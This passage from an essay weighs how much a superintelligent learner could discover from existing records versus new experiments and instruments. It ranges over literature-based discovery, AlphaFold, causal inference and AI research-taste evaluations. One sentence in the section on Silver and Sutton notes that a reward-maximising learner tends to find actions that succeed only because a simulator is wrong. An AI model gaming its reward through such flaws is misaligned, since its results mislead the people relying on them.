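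Could this be a coincidence? If a searcher tries N explanations, and each has to match b independent bits of the record, the expected number of matches by pure chance is

N × 2^(−b)

The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. If we allow 10,000 seeds for each starting second, the procedure could have produced about 630 billion different seeds. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, so the chance that an unrelated seed would be among those 630 billion is less than one in 10³⁶. The same procedure also produces the seeds of the other four main curves, so there is no serious doubt that it was used to generate them.

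The numbers were much better evidence here than human memory. Solinas's story had the right year, 1997, for most of the curves but the wrong method, so people who believed it could have kept trying jokes indefinitely. Leaving the story out may have helped Claude, but one success isn't enough to show that it did.

Valsorda also used the result to test the suspicion about the NSA. Even if the agency had picked its starting times on purpose, it would have had only about 30 bits of freedom in choosing a seed. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to aim for a hypothetical class of weak curves, but their method needed 70 bits of freedom, about a trillion times as many choices.

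Valsorda could not work out why the NSA published only about half of the seeds that pass the known tests. One possible reason is a bug in a program from 1997. If no copy of that program survives, the published seeds may not contain enough information to show whether this is right.

### Papers that nobody had put together

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, coined the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from separate publications nobody has read together. His best-known example, from 1986, concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers and toes clamp shut. Some medical papers reported that patients with Raynaud's tended to have thick blood, platelets that clumped too easily and vessels that narrowed too readily. Other papers, mostly about diet and heart disease, reported that fish oil thinned the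 blood and made platelets less likely to clump and vessels less likely to narrow. The two groups of papers did not cite each other. Swanson, who had done no experiments, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

In 1989, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a trial in which 32 patients with Raynaud's took either fish oil or olive oil. Among patients with no underlying disease, five of the 11 who took fish oil stopped having attacks when exposed to cold, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. If fish oil had no effect, a difference at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in eight. Fish oil also delayed the onset of attacks in these patients, but it did not help patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease. The trial gives Swanson's suggestion only weak support.

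His reasoning also fell short of proof. Fish oil changes the blood, and Raynaud's patients have unusual blood, but the unusual blood might be a result of the disease and not a cause. Such arguments are easy to produce in large numbers. With 10,000 substances and 10,000 diseases, there are 100 million pairs to consider. If the substance really helps in 1,000 of them, a reader who judged each pair correctly 99 percent of the time would pick out 990 real treatments and about a million false ones, so only about one lead in a thousand would be worth following. For half of the leads to be real, the reader could wrongly accept only about one false pair in 100,000. A superintelligent learner might manage that where the literature is good enough, but no reader can if the papers would look the same whether or not the treatment works.

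AI systems have since produced leads of this kind that held up in the laboratory. In 2025 Google tested its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and criticise hypotheses, on a question that José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent years on. The team wanted to know how certain pieces of parasitic DNA get into many different species of bacteria. It had confirmed by experiment, but not yet published, that the parasites make their own shells and attach tails from different viruses. The tail determines which bacteria they can enter. The AI system ranked this explanation first within two days.

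New Scientist later reported that the system had received the team's 2023 paper about parasites that steal viral tails. The researchers had assumed that this happened only inside an infected cell, and the AI did not make that assumption. So the final step was short, although experts had missed it for years. Penadés said that all the pieces had already been published.

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, was closer to Swanson's original case. In 2025 it searched the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. After one round of laboratory tests, it suggested ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma, and human researchers found that the drug increased the cells' uptake of debris. This result in cultured cells is still far from showing that ripasudil improves patients' sight.

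### Patterns in stored DNA

No human has read most stored DNA sequences. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that biologists search sequence databases with programs that look for features chosen in advance, which can miss unusual things that lack those features. Their team at Anthropic asked Claude agents to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

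The agents worked for 21.5 hours and used 215.6 million tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). That is about one token for every nine clusters, so they could not have read most of the database and must have relied on ordinary programs to narrow it down. They picked out about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes and sent 19 reports to the human scientists. One report described a system now called ART. An agent reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, from a virus that infects bacteria, had noticed a run of evenly spaced repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system adapted for gene editing.

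Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a research programme that explores DNA datasets, generates hypotheses and tests them in the company's laboratory. ART was discovered in the stored sequences, and part of the follow-up also used existing data. In another group's published measurements from a virus infecting *Staphylococcus* bacteria, RNA from the repeats made up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Human scientists then showed in new laboratory tests that the repeats give rise to a set of distinct short RNAs. Nobody has yet shown that the enzyme is active, or what the system does.

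Some biologists thought Anthropic had made too much of this. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the Japanese version of an article by James O'Donnell, quotes one who wrote that finding odd genes and repeats is often the easy part. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports a Copenhagen biologist's claim that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. If that work was unpublished, the agents could not have learned of it by reading. The agents still found something real in data that anyone could have searched, and the criticism is mainly about who was first and how much the finding matters.

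Other discoveries have gone further because more experiments followed. Faure, Saito and colleagues, in *TIGR-Tas*, started from one part of the CRISPR protein Cas9 and repeatedly searched for proteins with a similar sequence or shape. They found a new family that uses RNA to find its target in DNA, and showed in the laboratory that they could direct one of its members to cut chosen DNA in human cells. Bacteria often carry their defences against viruses close together in the genome. Duerkop (2026), in *Small serine recombinases are markers for antiphage defense system discovery*, used a gene that commonly sits beside these defences to find others, and experiments supported the results.

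### AlphaFold and the protein archive

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it can do. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years, so searching by shape on a large scale became practical only with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

AlphaFold learned from two archives. One was the Protein Data Bank, which began in 1971 with seven structures and had about 170,000 by 2020, all determined through laboratory work. The other held the sequences of billions of proteins from different species. Suppose that, across related proteins, the amino acid at position 20 tends to differ whenever the one at position 85 does. The two probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one can allow or require a change in the other. AlphaFold's network used the known structures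 to learn how to infer a protein's complete shape from many such clues.

Jumper and colleagues, who built AlphaFold, reported in 2021 that its typical error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, just under a ten-millionth of a millimetre. The next best method in the same contest had an error of 2.8 ångströms. Laboratories had already determined the structures but not released them, so the organisers could check the predictions against real measurements at almost no extra cost.

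Ahdritz and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold needed all 170,000 structures by retraining OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold, on smaller samples. Early in training, the version trained on 10,000 protein chains, about 8 percent of the full set, was nearly as accurate as the version trained on all of them. The Protein Data Bank had roughly 10,000 structures by 1999. A much better learner might therefore have solved the problem years earlier, although far fewer protein sequences were available then, and sequences supplied many of the clues.

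AlphaFold does badly where either archive has little data. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences. When DeepMind applied it to human proteins in 2021, it made confident predictions for 58 percent of the amino acids, compared with 17 percent covered by experimental structures. Many of the rest are in stretches with no fixed shape, so no single predicted shape would be correct. Some proteins switch between two shapes, and Chakravarty and Porter found in 2022 that 94 percent of AlphaFold's predictions for such proteins matched one known shape and missed the other. RNA also folds, but the structure archive contains far fewer RNAs than proteins, and in a 2022 contest the best RNA predictions came from teams that did not use deep learning.

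DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and the 2024 version of AlphaFold also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Other biologists have used such predictions to discover facts that were not in the deposited data. In 2024 Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna used AlphaFold to look for proteins that bind to those that let a sperm attach to an egg. It predicted that three sperm proteins form a single complex, including Tmem81, which had no known role in fertilization. Experiments in fish supported the prediction, and male fish and mice without Tmem81 were infertile.

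### When a good fit misleads

In the clearest of these successes, the existing evidence ruled out most other answers, and people could easily check a proposed answer or had already done the experiment that would confirm it. If either condition is missing, a learner searching old records can become confident in a wrong answer.

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated how much flu there was from Google searches. Its designers compared 50 million search terms with official figures on doctor visits and kept the 45 that fitted best. But the figures covered only a few winters, and many searches peak in winter, including those about high-school basketball. With so many terms and so few winters, some terms unrelated to flu were almost certain to fit well. Lazer and colleagues showed in 2014 that the system's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Projecting forward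 from three-week-old official figures would have been more accurate.

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures, found by its GNoME model after learning from databases of known materials and calculations. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Many contained scarce radioactive elements, and others were slight variants of familiar materials. Some of the rest may well be valuable, but a laboratory has to make a crystal to find out, which is much slower than checking a proof in Lean.

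An older warning from astronomy is the rule that Johann Titius and Johann Bode published in the eighteenth century. In units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, it puts Mercury at 0.4 and the other planets at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ᵏ, where k is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on, with a gap at k = 3. All six planets known at the time fitted to within about 5 percent. But if each distance could have been anywhere within a range of a factor of two, a match that close gives only about 2.8 bits of evidence, or 17 bits for all six. Someone who tried 1,000 simple formulas, with 100 settings of the numbers in each, should expect about one of the 100,000 combinations to fit that well by chance.

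The rule then did better than chance would suggest. Uranus, discovered in 1781, fitted it, and so did Ceres, found in the gap in 1801. But the rule put the next planet at 38.8 units, and Neptune is at 30.1.

Yet existing records did contain good evidence of where to find Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier worked out its position from decades of observations showing that Uranus strayed from its predicted path. He assumed a distance close to the one the rule gave, so his orbit for Neptune was much too large, but the direction he calculated was nearly right. Johann Galle pointed the Berlin observatory's telescope there on the night of 23 September 1846 and found the planet within one degree of the predicted place.

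## What experiments reveal that records cannot

Galle only had to look in the right place to find Neptune. But observation is often not enough to predict what would happen if somebody changed something, for example whether a drug would prevent heart attacks or whether switching off a gene would kill a cancer cell. Even a vast number of records of what normally happens may not be enough to answer such a question.

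### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose biologists notice that two genes, X and Y, tend to be on in the same cells. One explanation is a hidden signal, U, that drives both. Say the signal is on in half of all cells and each gene independently matches it 90 percent of the time. In a cell where X is on, the signal has a 0.9 chance of being on too, so the chance that Y is on is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

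Another explanation is that there is no hidden signal and X itself controls Y, which matches it 82 percent of the time. On average, 10,000 cells would look like this under either explanation:

| | Y on | Y off |
|---|---|---|
| X on | 4,100 | 900 |
| X off | 900 | 4,100 |

A learner can't use these records to choose between the two explanations, because any set of observations is equally probable under both. Bayesian updating multiplies the odds by 1 for every cell, so a billion more cells would leave the odds unchanged. Y might instead control X, which would produce the same table.

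The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(Y | do(X)) for how often Y would be on if somebody switched X on. P(Y | X), by contrast, is how often Y is on in cells where X happens to be on. The table gives only P(Y | X), which is 82 percent, but an experimenter who wants to control Y needs P(Y | do(X)).

To find it, the experimenter can pick cells at random and switch X on in all of them. X then no longer depends on the signal. If the signal drives both genes, Y goes on following the signal and is on in 50 percent of the cells. If X controls Y, then Y is on in 82 percent. In that case each cell provides, on average,

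0.82 log₂(0.82/0.5) + 0.18 log₂(0.18/0.5) ≈ 0.32 bits

of evidence for the right explanation. Odds of 1,000 to 1 require log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so about 31 cells are enough. If the hidden signal is responsible, each cell provides 0.38 bits and about 26 are enough. Some 30 altered cells can therefore settle what a billion undisturbed ones can't, provided the method of switching X on doesn't affect Y by some other route.

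The table still limits what P(Y | do(X)) can be. X was already on in half of the cells, and Y was on in 82 percent of those, or 41 percent of all cells. Nobody saw what Y would have done in the other half if X had been on. Y could have been on in anywhere from none to all of them, so P(Y | do(X)) must lie between 41 and 91 percent. Observing more cells would make the estimates of these two limits more precise but would not narrow the range between them.

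Other kinds of record can narrow the range. A learner with measurements of the signal U could compare cells in which U is the same. If U drives both genes, Y would be on in 90 percent of the cells with U on, whether or not X was on. But this works only if someone has measured U and the learner can rule out other hidden causes. Some variables also vary more or less at random in nature, such as which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits, so ordinary records of them contain something close to an experiment. A superintelligent learner would probably find many more of these natural experiments than people have.

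In observational studies, women who took hormones after menopause had less heart disease than women who didn't, and many doctors concluded that the hormones protected them. The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, then randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. In 2002 its investigators reported 29 percent more coronary heart disease in the hormone group. Six years later, epidemiologists reanalysed one of the large observational studies as if it were a trial, comparing women who started hormones with similar women who did not. Differences in how long after menopause the women had started and how long researchers had followed them then explained most of the disagreement with the trial. A better reader of the records could therefore have avoided much of the mistake, but people learned of the mistake from the trial.

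### Reading about other people's experiments

Libraries also contain the results of experiments, and readers can learn about causes from them. If a paper reports the effects of switching on X in 30 cells, the reader gets the same ten bits of information as the experimenter, less whatever the report leaves out. The JUMP dataset of treated cells is one such record, because the laboratories chose which compound each group of cells received.

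A learner can also pick up how to experiment from recorded data. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained agents only to imitate an expert. The expert first intervened on variables to find out which affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. When the agents were later allowed to act for themselves, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in their training. Language models, which had learned only by predicting text, could also apply such a strategy to new cases after seeing a few worked examples with explanations.

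This shows that a learner can learn how to experiment without having done experiments. The experiments are still necessary, because the agents succeeded only when they could intervene. In the example of the two genes, reading could teach a learner to switch X on in cells picked at random, but the learner would still have to do it or find a report by someone who had. Lampinen and colleagues say that hidden common causes remain a problem for passive learners and that active learning can be much more efficient. They also leave open whether the result would hold in practice without their simplifying assumptions.

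The learner would still lack the results of an enormous number of experiments that nobody has run. The compounds in the JUMP dataset alone form 6.7 billion pairs, so testing each pair once would take about 58,000 times as many treatments as testing each compound once. Varying the dose and timing, and using all the other types of human cell, would add many more. The learner wouldn't need to test every pair. If most pairs do roughly what their members do separately, it could predict those from the existing data and test only the pairs it was unsure about. It would still have to test some, because the records for two compounds tested separately might be identical whether or not the compounds interfere with each other.

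### A learner with no human data

Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, think AI should get most of its knowledge from its own actions. They argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI trained to imitate people is running out of useful data and can't learn anything from that data that people don't already know. They want agents that learn continuously over months or years and act on the world through instruments as well as words. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. Silver and Sutton want these rewards to come from measured results instead of a person's opinion of the agent's plans.

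Silver and Sutton's best argument against learning from people alone comes from history. An AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by making hypotheses and testing them. Silver and Sutton say that even a very sophisticated agent becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge" if it can't test its ideas against the world.

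Physics needed new observations to progress, but the people who explained them didn't have to make them. Kepler found his laws in Tycho Brahe's measurements, and Einstein explained a shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured before he was born. In mathematics, Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. It solved new problems, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because AlphaProof could learn nothing about cells or planets from the proof checker.

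Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. In a 2026 announcement by the chipmaker NVIDIA, he said that researchers had largely solved how to build systems that know what humans know, and that the harder problem was building systems that discover new knowledge for themselves. Sequoia Capital's *Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by one of the company's investors, describes the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers everything from its own experience, starting with basic motor skills, without human data. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that investors put $1.1 billion into the company in April 2026, at a valuation of $5 billion. The forecasting company FutureSearch found no paper, demonstration or benchmark from Ineffable Intelligence, and its median forecast for a first public technical result was November 2027.

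The goal is worth taking seriously because a version of it worked in the board game Go. Silver's team at DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and gave it the rules but no human games. Starting from random moves, it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor AlphaZero found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

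The rules of Go determine the position after every move and who wins at the end, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. A learner with unlimited computing power could work out the best move in every position from the rules alone. Self-play, like a mathematical proof, only makes explicit what the rules already imply. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but it started with the rules, which completely describe the only environment it had to deal with.

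MuZero, a later DeepMind program, is a partial exception because it planned its moves without the rules, using a model it had learned from play. But it still needed correct responses to its moves, and for Go a computer could provide these millions of times a day.

Nobody can write down the rules for a cell as they can for Go. Suppose a programmer builds a simulator of the two genes on the assumption that X controls Y. A learner could practise in it a billion times and become certain that switching on X turns on Y in 82 percent of cells. If a hidden signal is responsible instead, the figure in real cells will be 50 percent. By the data processing inequality, a simulator can't provide more information about the world than its makers put into it. Small errors also build up. If a simulator had an independent 99 percent chance of getting each step right, it would get through 200 steps, an ordinary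 length for a game of Go, without an error only 13 percent of the time. A learner that is good at earning rewards will also tend to find actions that succeed only because the simulator is wrong.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems never moved from simulators with clear rewards to open-ended real-world problems. They propose that an agent build its own model of how its actions affect the world and keep correcting it against real results. Sutton has since gone further. In an interview summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, who have founded their own company, call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complicated than any simulator. NVIDIA, by contrast, describes its work with Ineffable as preparation for models that learn "through simulation and experience". How far Ineffable can get will depend a good deal on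 how much of that experience comes from outside the computer.

Rewards are a further difficulty. Go has one goal, and its rules determine who has achieved it. Silver and Sutton suggest that a science agent could learn from measurements such as the strength of a material or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Learning from a material's strength seems practical, because an agent can make a sample, break it and try again. Learning from carbon dioxide levels is harder, because there is only one atmosphere. It doesn't reset after each attempt, and it changes for so many reasons that an agent could hardly tell which of its own actions had helped.

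A superintelligent learner also has no obvious reason to give up human data. AlphaGo Zero could ignore human games because it could produce better ones within days, but a learner that ignored the archives could not replace the ultraviolet measurements that ended in 1996. Ignoring the archives might help it avoid some inherited mistakes, but so could reading them sceptically and testing the doubtful parts. Silver and Sutton do not call for excluding human data either. They want experience to outgrow it, and AlphaProof began with human proofs.

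### How well AI now chooses experiments

If a learner has to run experiments, it matters how well it chooses them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on eight AI research problems, such as how best to select data for training a model. To separate the choice of experiments from programming skill, each model or person described experiments in words, and the same AI coding agent carried them out. Each attempt could last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a processor for AI work.

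Jaffe and Sherburn mainly measure how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given result. If the best expert attempt took 20 hours to reach some score and a model took 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The comparison somewhat favored the humans, because it used the best of at least two expert attempts on each problem, from 24 experts in all, but averaged each model's runs.

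Among the best models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the final result, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only about every 15 months, and that rate has not increased.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how far thinking can replace experimenting. They required Claude Opus 5.0 to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began writing down numerical predictions in advance and deciding what results would make it stop an experiment early. Its estimated efficiency rose by 38 percent, but the interval runs from a 14 percent loss to a gain of more than 100 percent, so the benefit is uncertain.

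In another test, models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments without running them. Guessing that each score would be the same as the previous experiment's gave an error of 0.608. Repeating some of the experiments with different random starting points showed that chance variation would give even a perfect forecaster an error of at least 0.211, which more intelligence would not reduce. Models have closed about half the gap between those two figures, and if the trend continues, they will have closed 90 percent of it by late 2030.

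The models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from chance variation. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to measure this variation. A researcher who tries 20 useless changes once each and keeps the best should expect an apparent improvement of nearly 1.9 standard deviations by chance alone.

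Every problem also came with a quick, reliable way to score a solution. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, but we would expect one, since a researcher who doesn't know how to measure success has to work that out first.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the submitted solutions and about 1,600 other experiments. It found that none of the models had invented anything, in the sense of using a component that did not exist in the literature. The human experts' solutions contained no inventions either, so this may not be a fundamental weakness of the models. Of the experts' solutions, 20 percent tuned a known method, 72 percent combined known parts and 8 percent modified a part. A fixed problem with 40 hours of computing may not reward invention.

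TasteVal is much stronger evidence of experimental skill than the tests by Lampinen and colleagues, but it gives less evidence about where the skill came from. AI companies train their newest models by trial and error as well as on text, so some of the skill may come from practice. The models also did not choose their own problems, and choosing problems is a large part of research.

The evidence on choosing what to work on is less favourable to AI, although it relies on human opinion as the standard. Anthropic asked experienced researchers to compare 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. It estimated that other researchers would agree with the resulting choices 77 percent of the time. The best model tested agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what human researchers in the same fields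 went on to do. The proposals often matched human papers on the problem and the reason for studying it, but much less often on the concrete approach. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. But a proposal that matches no human paper could be a bad idea or a good one that people missed, and only carrying it out would show which.

### Inventing a new experiment

TasteVal's researchers, human or AI, worked with existing equipment whose controls they understood. King, who led the team behind the robot Adam, argues that this is still normal in automated science. Adam chose and ran its own experiments on yeast genes and became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way. In most systems since then, people have decided in advance which instruments and materials the machine can use, which actions it can take and what counts as success.

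King says that to go beyond that, a machine must be able to change how it represents a problem, invent new experimental actions, recognise when an instrument is inadequate, and tell a failed theory from a failed experiment. Astronomy shows why the first ability matters. A more accurate telescope would not have helped Lalande discover Neptune if he had still thought it was a star, because he would still have taken its movement for an error.

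Cavendish needed a new kind of experiment and a better instrument to measure gravity, because the existing ways of dropping and weighing things could not reveal the attraction between two small objects, however cleverly people chose among them. The geologist John Michell had the idea of hanging a rod with a ball at each end from a thin wire, so that a tiny sideways pull would twist the wire, and Cavendish rebuilt the apparatus after Michell died. A superintelligent learner might well have thought of this design sooner, since the physics was available, but it would still have needed somebody to build it.

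Telling a failed theory from a failed experiment is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a learner thinks a theory is 80 percent likely to be true, and the theory predicts that a sample will glow, which it otherwise wouldn't. The apparatus works 70 percent of the time. If nothing glows, the probability of the theory falls only to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) ≈ 0.55

because the apparatus may well have failed. Now suppose the learner also tests a sample that is certain to glow if the apparatus is working, and it does glow. If that raises the chance that the apparatus was working to 99 percent, the same negative result reduces the probability of the theory to about 4 percent. The second sample tells the learner nothing about the theory directly, but without it the first result is hard to interpret. A learner designing an experiment has to think of such controls in advance, and to do that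 it has to imagine what might go wrong with a particular machine.

In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an AI agent had to write a recipe for a machine that builds mirrors from very thin layers of ruthenium and carbon. The researchers withheld their own recipe, which used 31 seconds for each ruthenium layer and 133 for each carbon layer, but the agent could get very close by arithmetic, since the constants for the process imply 31.26 and 133.44. It could not calculate whether the machine would behave as expected on the day, so the researchers gave it a measurement of what the machine had produced and let it decide whether to revise the recipe and try again.

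The researchers had set their test of success before making anything. The agent's mirror would be compared with one made from a recipe that a person had written in the same new format. The thickness of each pair of layers had to be within 3 percent of that in the other mirror, and the agent's mirror had to produce as many distinct X-ray reflections. The human-written recipe was meant to separate the agent's mistakes from problems with the new format and software. But the researchers never ran it, and instead compared the agent's mirror with the intended thickness and an older mirror. If the agent's mirror had failed, they could not have told from these comparisons whether the agent or the software was to blame.

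## What better instruments add, and where their returns diminish

Even a well-designed experiment fails if the instrument can't detect the effect. A better instrument may measure more precisely, reach wavelengths or sizes that earlier ones missed, cover more of the world, or take readings faster. Each of these gains has let scientists settle questions that nobody could have answered from the older data.

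### Four kinds of gain

Finer precision allowed physicists to detect gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. LIGO, a pair of American detectors 3,000 kilometres apart, uses laser light to compare the lengths of two perpendicular arms, each 4 kilometres long. The first wave it detected, in September 2015, changed the difference between them by at most about one part in 10²¹:

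4,000 m × 10⁻²¹ = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m

A gravitational wave detected by LIGO changed the length of the detector's arms by about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. LIGO can measure a change of one ten-thousandth of a proton's width, according to Krauss's *Discovery tools* (2026). Averaging many readings can reveal an effect smaller than the noise, but this wave passed in a fifth of a second and can't be measured again.

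Astronomers already had good evidence that gravitational waves exist. In 1974, Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pair of dead stars. Their orbit turned out to be shrinking at the rate general relativity predicts if waves carry energy away. But nobody could tell from existing data whether pairs of black holes ever merge, because they give off no light. The 2015 signal came from the merger of two black holes, about 36 and 29 times as massive as the Sun.

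X-ray astronomy opened a new range of wavelengths. The atmosphere absorbs X-rays, so ground observatories had no record of any from the sky. The Sun gives off only about a millionth of its energy as X-rays, and a learner that knew only about ordinary stars would have expected X-rays from other stars to be far too faint to detect. In 1962 Riccardo Giacconi's team launched a rocket to look for X-rays from the Moon and found a bright source in the constellation Scorpius, which gives off about a thousand times as much energy in X-rays as in visible light. Astronomers later matched it to a faint star that could be seen through ordinary telescopes, but its visible light had given them little reason to pick it out.

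With wider coverage, astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, though most had expected gravity to be slowing it. They could test this with distant exploding stars of a type whose true brightness they knew. Records of nearby explosions could not settle the question, because the history of the expansion has almost no effect on how bright those look. A typical galaxy has only about two such explosions every thousand years, but a team watching 10,000 galaxies should see about 20 a year. In the 1990s two teams used digital cameras that photographed thousands of galaxies at once, and found more than 50 distant explosions. These were roughly a fifth fainter, and therefore farther away, than they would have been without the acceleration.

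Faster sampling showed how cyclobutane, a ring of four carbon atoms, splits into two equal halves. Chemists knew the reaction's starting material and products, but disagreed about whether the two bonds broke together or one after the other. In 1994 Ahmed Zewail's group used extremely short laser pulses to detect the half-open molecule, which showed that the bonds broke one after the other. The half-open molecule lasted about 700 femtoseconds, or 0.7 trillionths of a second. Electrons move even faster, and Ferenc Krausz later produced a pulse of 650 attoseconds, about a thousandth of the half-open molecule's lifetime, as Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings reports.

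A new instrument can also reveal new information about an old object. The geologist William Buckland found a human skeleton in Wales in 1823 and insisted that it was no more than 2,000 years old. According to *The clock that starts ticking when something dies*, nobody could prove him wrong for over a century, until radiocarbon dating put the age at 33,000 to 34,000 years. Dating the skeleton required the bones themselves, because nothing Buckland wrote about them contained the necessary information.

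### How often discoveries depend on new tools

Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, examined how scientists made 761 major discoveries. These were all 533 that won Nobel Prizes from 1901 to 2022 and 228 others from seven books listing the greatest scientists or discoveries in history. Every discovery relied on what Krauss calls a sophisticated method or instrument, but the definition includes statistics and mathematics, so even Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes counts. The more informative findings are that 94 percent of the discoveries involved collecting observations and 75 percent involved an experiment.

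In *There is Nothing so Theoretical as a Good Method* (2012), the psychologist Anthony Greenwald classified 77 Nobel awards from 1991 to 2011 as for either method or theory, and put 63 of them, or 82 percent, under method. The share was 71 percent in physics, 85 percent in chemistry and 91 percent in medicine. Krauss's *Discovery tools* counts only 149 of the 533 prize-winning discoveries, or 28 percent, as methods.

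Most of this disagreement is probably about what counts as method. Greenwald counted the discovery of a new particle as method because it came from experiment, while Krauss counted only the tools themselves. Greenwald also judged that 71 percent of the method awards, or about 58 percent of all the awards, were for newly created methods. Greenwald did not include the award for the accelerating universe in that group, judging that the two teams had mainly pushed existing technology further.

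All these figures come from successes, and the prizes are a biased sample of successes. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and the committees rarely reward a theory until somebody has confirmed it. Peter Higgs predicted a particle in 1964 and won the prize in 2013, the year after CERN announced that it had found the particle. The studies leave out instruments that found nothing, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a new instrument is to lead to a discovery. They also don't show how many of the discoveries a better thinker could have made with the old tools.

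In *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, Krauss (2025) traced the origins of more than 350 scientific fields and concluded that every one depended on a new method or tool. But about a quarter of these fields, such as laser physics, are the study of the tool itself, so for them the conclusion is true by definition.

Many important tools were cheap to develop, a finding that is more useful for judging a superintelligent learner. Krauss lists the ten that led to the most later prize-winning discoveries, and six of them cost less than $1,000 to develop in today's money. Ernest Lawrence built the first working model of his particle accelerator for about $25 in 1929. Most of the inventors began with a specific fault in an older tool. As with Cavendish's apparatus, a better thinker might have found the solution years earlier, and somebody could have built it quickly. LIGO,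 by contrast, cost over a billion dollars, and more than 40 years passed between the first detailed design and the first detection.

Nature's *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026), a review of Krauss's book on the subject, suggests that helping to design instruments might be AI's most important contribution to science. Some evidence for this comes from 2025, when the physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a search algorithm to find 50 layouts for gravitational-wave detectors that should outperform the best human designs. The improvement is calculated, and nobody has yet built one of these detectors at full size.

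### What tenfold better measurement buys

For some questions, even a much better instrument helps only a little. In a chaotic system, such as Lorenz's simulated weather, small errors keep doubling. If an error starts at e₀ and doubles every D days, it reaches e₀ × 2^(t/D) after t days. Suppose a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

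t = D log₂(E/e₀)

Making measurements ten times as precise divides the initial error e₀ by ten, which extends the prediction horizon by D log₂ 10, or about 3.3 D, where D is the time the error takes to double. Each further tenfold improvement in precision adds the same amount.

| Initial error smaller by a factor of | Days gained if errors double every day | Days gained if errors double every 5 days |
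|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 million | 20 | 100 |

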